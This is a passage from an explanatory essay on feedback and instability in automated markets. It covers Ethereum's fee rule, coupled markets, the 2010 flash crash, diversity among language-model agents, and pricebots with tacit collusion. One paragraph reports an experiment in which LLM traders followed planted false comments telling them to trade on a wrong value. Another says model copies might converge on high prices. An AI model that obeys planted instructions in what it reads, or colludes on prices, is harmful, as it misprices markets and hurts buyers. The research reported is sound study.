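*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues, 2021) analysed the rule before its launch. In one of its examples, a block holds 1,000 transactions, and 3,000 users arrive before each block, willing to pay amounts spread evenly between 200 and 230. At a fee of 225, about 500 users would pay, which is the target for each block. If the fee is 220 instead, 1,000 users will pay, so the block fills and the fee rises to 247.50. Nobody will pay that, so the next block is empty and the fee drops to 216.56, which fills the block after it. The fee stays fairly close to 225,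 but the blocks alternate between full and empty.

The example is unstable because the users value their transactions so similarly. Let λ be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand falls when the fee rises by 1%. If the fee is x% too high, demand is about λx% below target, and the rule lowers the fee by 0.125λx%. The next deviation is therefore

(1 − 0.125λ) × x

which shrinks only if λ is below 16. In the example, λ is 45 at the balanced fee. Leonardos and colleagues went further and proved that for any step size, however small, some pattern of demand makes the fee formally chaotic. It then has repeating cycles of every length, along with paths that come close together and separate again forever. This shows that no step size is safe for every possible demand. It doesn't show that Ethereum's actual demand produces chaos.

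*Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* (Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues, 2022) proved that long-run average block size lies between the target and 6.27% above it, whether or not the fee settles. The small excess arises because a full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 1.125 × 0.875, or about 0.984. Full blocks therefore have to be slightly more common than empty ones to keep the fee from drifting downwards.

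Live data partly match these results. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) examined the first weeks after launch. In one calm stretch of 450 blocks, the fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei (billionths of Ethereum's currency unit) while block sizes swung between empty and full. Blocks averaged about 2.9% above their target size at first. The excess fell to about 2.0% in September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it creates blocks.

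Reijsbergen and colleagues took the swings as confirmation of the theory, but the swings don't prove chaos, because before the 2022 change blocks arrived at random intervals, and a block that followed a long gap had more transactions waiting for it. The average excess doesn't prove chaos either, because any fluctuation in block size, random or chaotic, pushes the average above the target. Leonardos and colleagues themselves suggested that the excess might have fallen because blocks began to arrive at regular intervals.

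Recent evidence suggests that Ethereum's fee market is mostly stable. Ambrosia and Mizrach (2026), in *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem*, found that between 37.7% and 48.5% of blocks were above target on any given day from January 2024 to March 2026. If blocks alternated between full and empty, slightly more than half would be above target. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, cite estimates of Ethereum's elasticity from 9.09 to 16.29, with 12.45 preferred. At 12.45, a fee that is 1% too high becomes 0.56% too low after the next block and soon settles. But the top of the range is just past the stability limit of 16, so the margin isn't large.

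Anchuri and Mamageishvili (2026), in *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2*, estimated a much smaller response, with a 10% higher fee reducing gas use on Ethereum by only about 0.06% in 2025. They measured how much gas a user's transactions consumed in an hour, holding the number of transactions fixed. The fee rule's stability depends instead on how many transactions drop out of the next block.

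Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed a variable step that is small in calm periods and larger when demand jumps. It greatly reduced the swings in their simulations, but Ethereum has kept the fixed 12.5% step.

### Why coupling stable markets might make them unstable

The cases so far each involve a single network or market. In *The Instability of Markets* (1995), Hogg, Huberman and Youssefmir of the Xerox PARC group considered what happens when many markets, each stable by itself, become linked. They were writing after the Mexican currency crisis had shaken other countries' stock markets, and they also had computer networks in mind.

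Suppose there are n markets. After a small disturbance, each one on its own would return to its equilibrium price at a rate D. But a rise in one market's price also pushes up the price in each of the others, with an average strength μ. The push might come from traders who switch to a substitute, or who expect the two prices to move together. If all n prices are slightly too high by the same amount, each market pulls its own price down with strength D while the other n − 1 markets push it up with strength μ each. The disturbance therefore grows or shrinks at the rate

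E ≈ μ(n − 1) − D

E is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the prices affect one another. Disturbances die out if E is negative, but even the smallest grows if E is positive.

With D = 3 and μ = 0.05, for instance, E reaches zero at 61 markets, and any larger number is unstable. Recovery slows before that point. A single market recovers from most of a disturbance in about a third of a time unit. With 51 linked markets, E is −0.5 and the same recovery takes two time units, six times as long.

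The result depends heavily on the signs of the links. If a rise in one price is as likely to lower another price as to raise it, the effects partly cancel. For symmetric links with standard deviation σ, Hogg and colleagues give the largest eigenvalue as 2σ√n − D. With D = 3 and σ = 0.05, the stability limit is 900 markets instead of 61.

Clustering also lets a system grow larger before it becomes unstable. Hogg and colleagues arranged markets in pairs, pairs of pairs and so on, and multiplied the strength of a link by 0.55 for every level that separated two markets. With D = 3, the system became unstable at 32 markets. It would have become unstable at seven if every pair had been linked at the full strength of 0.55. Stability depends on the total push on each market, and in a clustered system most of the other markets are distant and contribute little. With a factor of 0.4, the average total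 push can never exceed 2, however many markets join, so the system stays stable on average, though random variation in the links could still make a particular system unstable.

The obvious objection is that real links aren't random. Hogg and colleagues knew little about the actual links, so they treated all possible matrices as equally likely. But traders choose their links and tend to abandon those that lose money. Ecologists had raised a similar objection to the biologist Robert May's 1972 argument that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable.

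A more specific problem is that the formula keeps D fixed as n grows. In standard economic theory, buyers who have more substitutes for a good react more strongly to its own price, so D rises too. If all goods are substitutes and all their prices rise together relative to money, people buy less of them overall. The combined effect of the other markets then can't exceed D, which is why Wellman's markets settle when goods are gross substitutes. The instability requires another kind of link between markets, such as traders who buy in one market just because prices have risen in another. Hogg and colleagues included expectations of this kind, so their argument is consistent, but it applies less to ordinary trade than the formula suggests.

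### Linked blockchains

Zhou and colleagues test coupling more concretely. Cosmos and Polkadot are systems of many blockchains, several of which set their fees by Ethereum's rule. A transaction that crosses from one chain to another pays fees on both but reaches the second chain some blocks later. The second chain's fee therefore responds partly to transactions that users sent based on an old price.

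If all of a chain's traffic arrives L blocks late, its fee is stable only if

step size × elasticity < 2 sin(π / (2(2L + 1)))

With no delay, as on Ethereum, the limit is 2. A one-block delay lowers it to 1, and a five-block delay to 0.28. In simulations with an elasticity of 16 and a five-block delay, the largest safe step fell from 0.125 to 0.019 when 99% of a chain's traffic came from elsewhere.

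These simulations support one part of the 1995 argument and qualify another. An unstable chain could disturb its neighbours, typically filling about 31% of their blocks even when they adjusted their own fees very cautiously. But the number of chains made little difference, because the model divides a chain's traffic into fixed shares, so adding chains splits the same total influence among more neighbours. The strength of the links and the delay mattered much more.

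So far this is a forecast. Zhou and colleagues calculate that two chains, Cosmos Hub and Osmosis, already use steps larger than their safe limits, if demand there is as elastic as they assume for Ethereum. Neither chain has shown the instability, apparently because both have too little traffic for the rule to take effect. Zhou and colleagues propose adding to the rule a term that cancels the response to old prices, a change each chain could adopt on its own.

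### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had the fast programs and close links that worried the Xerox PARC group. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

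Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 pm a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

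That is a feedback loop with a delay of about a minute, and its signal was misleading because high volume did not mean there were many willing buyers. The fall then spread to the stock market because the two markets were coupled. Traders who bought the cheap futures sold the corresponding shares and funds. Many firms' automated systems paused when prices moved too far, and buyers disappeared. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before, some at a penny or less.

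Other features of the crash do not match the predictions. Prices fell once and recovered, whereas the delay model predicts repeated swings. Some price data reached traders late, but the regulators did not consider this the main cause. The coupled-markets theorem concerns tiny disturbances that grow once the links are too many or too strong, but this disturbance was a very large order. The markets had much the same links the day before and the day after, and did not collapse then. Nobody measured D or μ, so the crash can't confirm the theorem's threshold.

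*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini trading records from the day of the crash and the three days before it. It found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash and traded as usual while prices fell. Those traders normally held small positions for a short time, so they could not absorb such a large sale, and they made the fall worse by competing for the few remaining buyers. The harm came from how their programs' ordinary rules combined with the large order. This finding fits the Xerox PARC group's general approach better than it fits either of the group's formulas.

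A circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after an extreme price move, stopped the fall in the futures market. At 2:45:28 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, then began to rise. In the terms of the delay model, the pause delayed the agents' decisions until they had more current information, which should help. This was one event, though, and some buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also covered only one market, and many individual shares reached their most extreme prices after it. The fall was too small to trigger the breakers for the whole stock market. In June 2010 US exchanges began to pause trading for five minutes in individual large-company shares that moved by 10% within five minutes. Hogg and colleagues had doubted that controls would help, because the controls could add links of their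 own, and had suggested accepting instability as the way traders learn. The five-second pause is evidence against applying that advice to crashes that unfold in minutes.

In a more recent cryptocurrency crash, automatic sales and coupling through shared collateral made the fall in prices much larger. President Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods started the fall on 10 October 2025. Exchanges' programs then automatically closed about $19 billion of positions that traders had built with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass. Each forced sale lowered prices and could trigger the next. On the exchange Binance, USDe, a token designed to stay worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it traded near a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued traders' collateral at its own market's price, so the local drop forced still more sales. The company later paid about $283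 million in compensation.

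## Does diversity stabilise agents, and are language models diverse enough?

Most of the programs in the cases above overreacted together because they followed similar rules and read the same reports. Hogg and Huberman's 1991 remedy was to let agents use different strategies and let the successful strategies spread. Whether this would work for language-model agents depends on how much they differ and in what ways.

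### Letting strategies compete

In *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, each agent has a strategy as well as a resource. One strategy might rely on reports that are 5 time units old and another on reports that are 45 units old. Strategies can also differ in bias, so that some agents favour resource 1 slightly. Agents reconsider their strategies at an average rate γ, and an agent that does so picks strategy s with probability

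η_s = (payoff earned by all agents using s) / (payoff earned by all agents)

The share of agents using s, written f_s, therefore changes at the rate

df_s/dt = −γ(f_s − η_s)

If 10% of agents use a strategy and earn 12% of the total payoff, more agents will adopt it. Resource use follows the earlier equation, except that ρ is now an average over the strategies in use. No agent has to know which strategy is best. Youssefmir and Huberman suggested that agents could copy successful neighbours or keep records of what had worked.

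The published run uses the two resources from the worked example, with α and γ both equal to 1. Its 100 strategies have delays evenly spaced from 5 to 45, and 99% of agents start with a delay of 5. At first the share of agents using resource 1 swings chaotically, as it would if strategies were fixed. Then the other strategies spread, and the share settles at a constant value.

Agents with even older information help stabilise the system because, when delays vary, some agents react to a past peak while others react to a past trough, and the reactions partly cancel. Youssefmir and Huberman's stability condition can be used to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose agents are spread evenly over delays from 5 to 45 time units. The swing closest to sustaining itself has a period of about 52 time units, and the spread cuts the strength of the agents' reaction to it from 3.41 to about 0.94.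 A swing needs a strength of about 1 to keep going, so this population is barely stable.

All the agents in this run apply the same decision rule to the same kind of report, and only the age of the report differs. Agents running identical software could therefore be diverse in this way.

### Bursts of instability

The rewards correct the mix of strategies only while resource use fluctuates. Once it is steady, old and new reports contain the same numbers, so every delay earns the same payoff. Agents keep changing strategies, but the mix now drifts at random. Many mixes are stable, but the drift sometimes reaches one that isn't. Resource use then starts to swing, some strategies earn more than others again, and the rewards push the mix back towards stability.

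Youssefmir and Huberman found these bursts when they simulated 5,000 agents with the same 100 strategies. The equations leave out chance, so they had not shown the bursts. Bursts also appeared in a second simulation, in which all 5,000 agents had a delay of 10 and chose among 20 biases towards one resource or the other. A larger population reduces this kind of drift less than it reduces ordinary random fluctuations.

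The speed of switching involves a trade-off between how often bursts happen and how long they last. In simulations with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, bursts were rare but slow to die out when the switching rate γ was 0.01, and more frequent but shorter when it was 0.2. If agents sometimes pick a strategy at random, the mix moves towards equal shares of every strategy. This should help if the equal mix is stable, but Youssefmir and Huberman pointed out that it causes more bursts if the equal mix is unstable.

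### What diversity costs

Thomas and Sycara compared unequal switching costs with fixed preferences for one resource or the other. They proved that, with infinitely many agents, the preferences move the system's resting point, which guarantees lower payoffs. Switching costs leave the resting point unchanged, and the system converges to it. This is probably because a preference affects every choice, while a switching cost matters only when an agent is about to move. Agents with high costs ignore small differences between resources, so fewer agents respond at once.

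Preferences seem to be harmful mainly when agents can't revise them. In Youssefmir and Huberman's version, agents could abandon a bias that lowered their payoff, and the system settled where both resources gave the same payoff.

The Minority Game, a simplified version of the El Farol problem from 1997, shows why shared strategies are harmful. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent typically has a few policies and uses the one with the best score so far. A policy is a table that lists a choice for every possible record of the last m winning sides. Wong, Lim and Gao studied what happens when many agents hold the same policies in *Multi-agent Cooperation in Diverse Population Games*. With m = 1, only four policies exist. Identical policies have identical scores, so all their holders adopt them at the same time and crowd onto the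 same side.

Wong and colleagues then gave each agent random initial biases between its policies, so that agents with the same policies switched at different times. Over a wide range, doubling this diversity halved the variance in the number of agents on each side, but the gains were smaller when diversity was extremely high.

### How similar are language models?

A monoculture is a population of agents built on the same or similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether buying models from different companies avoids a monoculture. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, and leaves out correct answers because two accurate models will often agree just by being right.

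One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first dataset, two models each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models. A shared developer added only 2 points. Accurate models mostly miss hard questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible. This may explain part of the accuracy effect, but the agents would still err together.

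Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

Exam questions are rather far from markets. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models to trade in 64 invented market situations. They removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then compared what was left. More capable pairs had more similar leftovers, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. If the leftovers have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their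 average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance. The link with capability is less certain, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can give different answers from one another when that is the goal. They asked 16 models and 301 people open questions such as "name any city in the world". Some participants simply answered, some aimed to match a partner, and others aimed to differ from one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

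| Aim | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models mostly understood the task. Their written reasoning in the "differ" condition was largely about finding obscure answers, but copies often found the same one. Agreement ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. Pairing different models removed most of the problem in this task, so buying from several companies is still worthwhile even though their models make many of the same errors.

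### Language-model agents in crowding games

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the Minority Game with 11 agents for 100 rounds and analysed the last 50. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. Winners gained 1 point and losers lost 1.

| Agents using Pro | Average payoff per round, Pro | Average payoff per round, Flash-Lite |
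|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

Payoffs are negative because the losing side is always larger. Eleven agents flipping coins would each lose about 0.25 per round, so a group of only Flash-Lite agents did about as well as chance, while a group of only Pro agents did much worse.

Chong and colleagues worked out when a better model should stop paying off. Suppose each ordinary agent leans towards one side with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. The two groups balance when the stronger agents' share is

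f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Above that share, the stronger agents are usually on the crowded side. With the measured values, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, the formula gives 0.14, and the advantage disappeared at about 0.13. The close match may be luck, because the prediction had a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.25 and each mix had only two or three runs. The losses also don't prove that Pro was reading the other agents' behaviour, because six agents who lean the same way are a majority of eleven, whatever their reason.

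In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, groups of three or four agents played an El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds. When four agents competed for two places, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overcrowded the bar in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each went with probability one half would have overcrowded it in 31%. The runs differed in several ways at once, so they are weak evidence that larger models are worse.

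Overcrowding also had a cause other than similarity. When three agents chose whether to go to a bar with one place, agents whose prompts made them optimistic overcrowded it 89% of the time, while cautious agents did so 25% of the time. Yet within each group, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists went too often, and varying the timing of their visits would not have fixed that.

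Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, found steadier attendance with 20 GPT-4o agents, which walked around a grid for 1,000 steps and could talk to those nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and attendance settled slightly above that number in all ten runs. The delay model would also predict stability here, because agents inside learned immediately when the bar was crowded, and walking prevented everyone from arriving together. Agents who had been inside longer were also more likely to stay when it filled up, which resembles Thomas and Sycara's unequal switching costs. The prompt gave the agents no goal, so the experiment did not test how well they compete.

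Agents can also fail by avoiding the better option. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used two identical roads, with an average travel time of 60 if traffic splits evenly and 100 if everyone takes the same one. In that setup, AI agents given the same warning avoided the emptier road, whereas people took it.

Agreement can be useful in an asset market. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. For each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), the price stayed closer to the true value when language-model agents made up a larger share of the traders.

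The benefit vanished when the agents all read the same false information. In each round, every agent read eight comments saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower figure. When language models did all the trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Because the comments contained instructions, this result is better evidence that agents obey a shared false message than that they reason alike. A mixture of models might have done little better, since they would all have read the same comments.

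### Ways to make copies differ

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of a model agreed less at the highest temperatures, but still more than people did when the aim was to differ. Having models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random worked better, with copies matching 12% of the time instead of 26%. Giving models the age, occupation and other traits of real participants moved their answers closer to people's, but it did not help different models avoid one another.

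Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number. The correlation between six Pro agents' choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still lost to Flash-Lite. Few agents used the number to randomise their choices. Pro's choices matched the obvious rule (side A if the number is below one half) only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance.

A perfect coin would not have preserved much of Pro's advantage either. According to Chong and colleagues' formula for large populations, if six in eleven agents use the better model, each must flip a coin in more than 86% of rounds to keep any advantage, and by then the model hardly matters. The random numbers seemed to help the group as a whole, which was Hogg and Huberman's concern. The variance of the overall vote fell from 1.60 to 1.06 times what coin flips would produce, although this comparison rests on a single run with the random numbers.

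Memory has had mixed results in making agents more diverse. Takata and colleagues' agents started with the same model and no memories, but their memories diverged, and one agent began leaving the crowded bar to make room for others. Chong and colleagues' Pro agents also saw their own past choices and payoffs, but their choices remained correlated. Three rounds of history may be too little for agents to develop differently.

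Roles may work better than memory for getting copies of a model to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play one-round games without communicating. On their scale, 0 is a standard benchmark for independent play and 1 is the best joint result. In a game that rewarded different choices, several smaller models scored below −0.5 because the copies chose alike, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies that reason identically can score this well only if they receive different information. The experiment queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2, and that difference may have been enough.

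The simplest remedy for agents that share resources may be to give them information of different ages, as in the 1991 run. An operator can do this without changing any model, and Mitzenmacher's load-balancing simulations also support it. Chong and colleagues and *Three AI-agents* gave every agent in a group equally recent results, so their experiments do not show whether the remedy works for language models.

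### Does competition keep agents different?

In Hogg and Huberman's model, competition creates diversity because agents who follow the crowd earn less. The same could happen when firms choose language models, because a firm may do better with a different model once enough competitors use the best one. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Raghavan, which similarly concluded that the most accurate model is not always the best choice when firms benefit from being different. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen job applicants. If both agents read the same documents, 69% of the people the firms hire are highly productive, compared with 73% if one agent reads CVs and the other reads cover letters.

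Ross and colleagues are more pessimistic, because each firm wants the most capable model even if everyone would be better off with more variety. This conflict is most likely where the harm falls on others, as in a market crash, because a firm that switches to an unusual model bears the cost but gets little of the benefit.

Firms may also change models too slowly to damp short swings. In the 1991 run, agents changed strategies as often as they changed resources. A firm may keep a model for months and use it for many tasks, so its choice of model cannot damp swings that last minutes. Agents would have to change their own strategies as results came in, for example by switching between data sources, and the bursts that Youssefmir and Huberman found might then return.

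### When similarity helps

Shared models are an advantage when a task requires agents to make the same choice, such as picking a common data format or a place to exchange messages. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, even different models matched more often than people did, partly by reasoning about each other. Models chose 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when they had to match a partner.

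This ability might also help programs leave the poor states that Ceccatto and Huberman described, such as all staying on a slow machine, because agents that all work out the same better option could move together. Sinishaw and colleagues tested a small version of this problem with stag hunt, a game in which players score highest if they all cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the others may not. Even some small models, such as Mistral 7B, came fairly close to the best joint result. But when teams of two or three agents played each other with three possible actions, nearly all the models fell below the benchmark, although those tests left out the two strongest models because of the cost.

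Copies that can find the same answer without communicating could also cause harm. If they set prices for rival sellers, they might settle on the same high price.

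## Do price-setting agents fight price wars or collude?

The IBM group's simulations produced both price wars and what economists call tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. With the same five sellers and the same buyers, one pricing rule led to endless undercutting, while a simpler rule kept prices close to what a monopolist would charge.

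### The shopbot model

*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) models a market in which all sellers offer the same good. Every buyer wants one unit and will pay up to v, and every seller can supply it at cost c. A share wA of the buyers are "Any Seller" buyers, who consider only one of the S sellers, picked at random. The remaining share, wB, are "Bargain Hunters", who use a shopbot to find the cheapest seller and buy there.

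The main simulations use v = 1, c = 0.5 and five sellers, and 75% of buyers are Bargain Hunters. The cheapest seller therefore serves 80% of the market (all the Bargain Hunters and a fifth of the other buyers), and every other seller serves 5%.

No fixed set of prices can last in this market. If all sellers charge the same profitable price, one can win every Bargain Hunter by charging slightly less. If one seller is the cheapest, it can raise its price to just below the next-lowest price and keep its customers. So in equilibrium, sellers choose their prices at random.

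The random prices have to be spread so that every price earns the same on average. A seller that charges v sells only to its share of the Any Seller buyers and earns wA(v − c)/S. A seller that charges p also serves the Bargain Hunters if all its rivals charge more. If F(p) is the probability that a seller charges p or less, then

(p − c) × [wA/S + wB × (1 − F(p))^(S−1)] = wA(v − c)/S

Setting F(p) to zero gives the lowest price worth charging:

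p* = c + wA(v − c) / (wA + wB × S)

With the values above, p* is 0.53125. Greenwald and Kephart compared three pricing rules:

- A game-theoretic seller draws its price at random from this distribution and ignores what its rivals are charging.
- A best-response seller looks up its rivals' current prices and picks the price that earns the most right now, on the assumption that rivals won't react.
- A trial-and-error seller knows nothing about buyers or rivals. It moves its price by a small random step, keeps going in the same direction while its profit rises, and turns round when its profit falls.

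### One price-war cycle, step by step

Suppose five best-response sellers all charge 1. Each serves a fifth of the buyers and earns 0.10 for every unit sold in the whole market. The smallest possible price cut is 0.002, so one seller drops to 0.998. It now serves 80% of the market and earns 0.398, almost four times as much as before. The next seller to reconsider drops to 0.996, and the undercutting continues.

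After about 234 cuts, the lowest price is 0.532. Another cut, to 0.530, would earn 80% × 0.030 = 0.024. Charging 1 to the 5% of buyers who come anyway would earn 5% × 0.5 = 0.025. So the next seller jumps to 1, and the others follow one by one. Once all but the cheapest seller have moved to 1, that seller can charge 0.998 and still be the cheapest, so it raises its price and the price war starts again.

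The cycle arises even though each seller knows its rivals' current prices exactly, because no seller considers how the others will respond. The oscillations that Huberman and Hogg studied, by contrast, depended on old information.

The table compares the three rules when all five sellers use the same one. Every buyer buys one unit, so the average price paid follows from the sellers' profits.

| Rule | Average profit per seller | Average price paid |
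|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.026 | 0.63 |
| Best response | 0.052 | 0.76 |
| Trial and error | 0.084 | 0.92 |
| Cartel (for comparison) | 0.100 | 1.00 |

Sellers in an endless price war earned about twice as much as they would have in equilibrium, because prices spent much of each cycle well above the bottom. These cycles also limit how much shopbots can save buyers. If the ChatGPT-based purchasing interfaces that Bichler mentions raised the share of Bargain Hunters from 75% to 95%, the average equilibrium price in the model would fall from 0.625 to 0.525. The average over a price-war cycle would fall only from 0.766 to 0.753, because each war would still start with prices near 1.

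### Rules that kept prices high

The trial-and-error sellers had the least information and charged the highest prices. When one of them cuts its price but stays above the cheapest rival, it gains no customers and earns less on each sale, so it raises its price again. The cheapest seller then finds that it can also charge more. Runs of rising prices are therefore faster and more reliable than runs of falling prices, which are easily interrupted.

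But sellers would have a reason to abandon this rule. Kephart and colleagues tested mixtures of rules in a similar market, where five trial-and-error sellers earned 0.039 each. A lone best-response seller among four trial-and-error sellers earned 0.069, while its rivals' profits fell to 0.023. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller does better by switching, but if all five switched, each would earn only 0.034.

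In *Foresight-based pricing algorithms in an economy of software agents* (1998), Gerald Tesauro and Kephart reported that even the smallest amount of lookahead could greatly reduce price wars or end them. They then turned to Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run value of its actions from experience. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with an entry for each combination of its own possible price and its rival's. Each entry estimates current profit plus discounted future profits. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, profit one step ahead counts half as much as profit now, and profit two steps ahead counts a quarter as much.

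A Q-learning seller facing one best-response rival learned to shorten the price war. It undercut the rival as usual until the rival's price fell below 0.196, then dropped its own price straight to 0.037. The rival responded by returning to the monopoly price of 0.5. Skipping the least profitable part of the cycle raised the Q-learner's average profit from 0.089 to 0.109, and the rival's profit rose almost as much.

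Two Q-learning sellers did better still. One of them learned to end each price war almost immediately, and prices never fell below 0.44. Together they earned about 97% of what a cartel would have earned, although one consistently earned more than the other. In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots* (2000), Kephart and Tesauro found that the two programs never quite settled on this unequal arrangement and kept making small adjustments around it. In *Pricing in Agent Economies Using Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2002), they found that Q-learning damped or eliminated price wars in three different market models. All of these results involved only two sellers, because the table of prices becomes too large to manage with three or more.

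Learning doesn't always raise prices. In a longer version of *Shopbots and Pricebots*, Greenwald and Kephart added "no-regret" sellers, which move towards prices that would have earned more in the past, and found that learning could lead to the game-theoretic equilibrium.

Price wars could also harm buyers. In one of the IBM models, brokers chose both their prices and which categories of news to sell. If one category was more popular, brokers abandoned the others to compete in it. Readers of the less popular categories could be left without a broker, and buyers as a whole were often worse off despite the lower prices.

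### Pricing programs on Amazon

Simple pricebots existed before most of this work appeared. When a customer asked about a book, the retailer Books.com checked the price at three competitors and undercut the lowest, typically by 1% of the retail price. Later, two Amazon sellers showed what could happen when such programs reacted only to each other.

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics, cost more than $1 million each. According to Eisen's account, which Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* quotes, the seller profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

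0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a price rises from $135 to $23.7 million in 51 days. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, before profnath's price fell to $106.23. Anderson thought profnath had noticed the error, while Eisen guessed that someone at Amazon had corrected it (UPI, 2011).

Neither program took account of costs, sales or profit, so this was neither a price war nor collusion. Prices grow without limit if the product of the two multipliers is above 1, and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb. The case supports the IBM group's general warning that sensible-looking rules can interact badly, but it provides little evidence about how profit-seeking programs behave.

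Better evidence comes from Leon Musolff's study *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, which uses data from a company that reprices goods for independent merchants on Amazon. Most purchases go to a single featured offer on each product's page, and Amazon weighs price heavily when choosing that offer. A merchant therefore faces something close to a market of Bargain Hunters.

Musolff found that when merchants began to use repricing software, their own prices fell by 16.9% and market prices fell by 9.7%. The IBM group had predicted this undercutting. But repricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a merchant's price to try to get rivals' programs to raise theirs. When a merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4%.

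The result is a cycle much like the IBM group's, but the price jumps for a different reason. A best-response seller raises its price when undercutting is no longer profitable. A merchant who uses resetting chooses a minimum price in advance, often well above cost, and the program raises the price after reaching that minimum. Some merchants reset every night, when few customers are awake to see the high price. Amazon and an independent merchant both sold one running shoe whose price went through a full cycle about every 1.7 hours but moved by only ten cents. The independent merchant's margin at the average price was about 35%, despite the direct competition.

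Musolff's model implies that the average price over such a cycle could equal the monopoly price. The effect on the whole marketplace was still small because cycles were fairly rare, even among products with at least one merchant using the software.

### What happens when one seller is faster

Kephart and colleagues found that when all sellers use the best-response rule, the one that reprices most often earns the most. They expected sellers to race to reprice ever faster, flooding shopbots with requests for rivals' prices until the shopbots began to charge for them.

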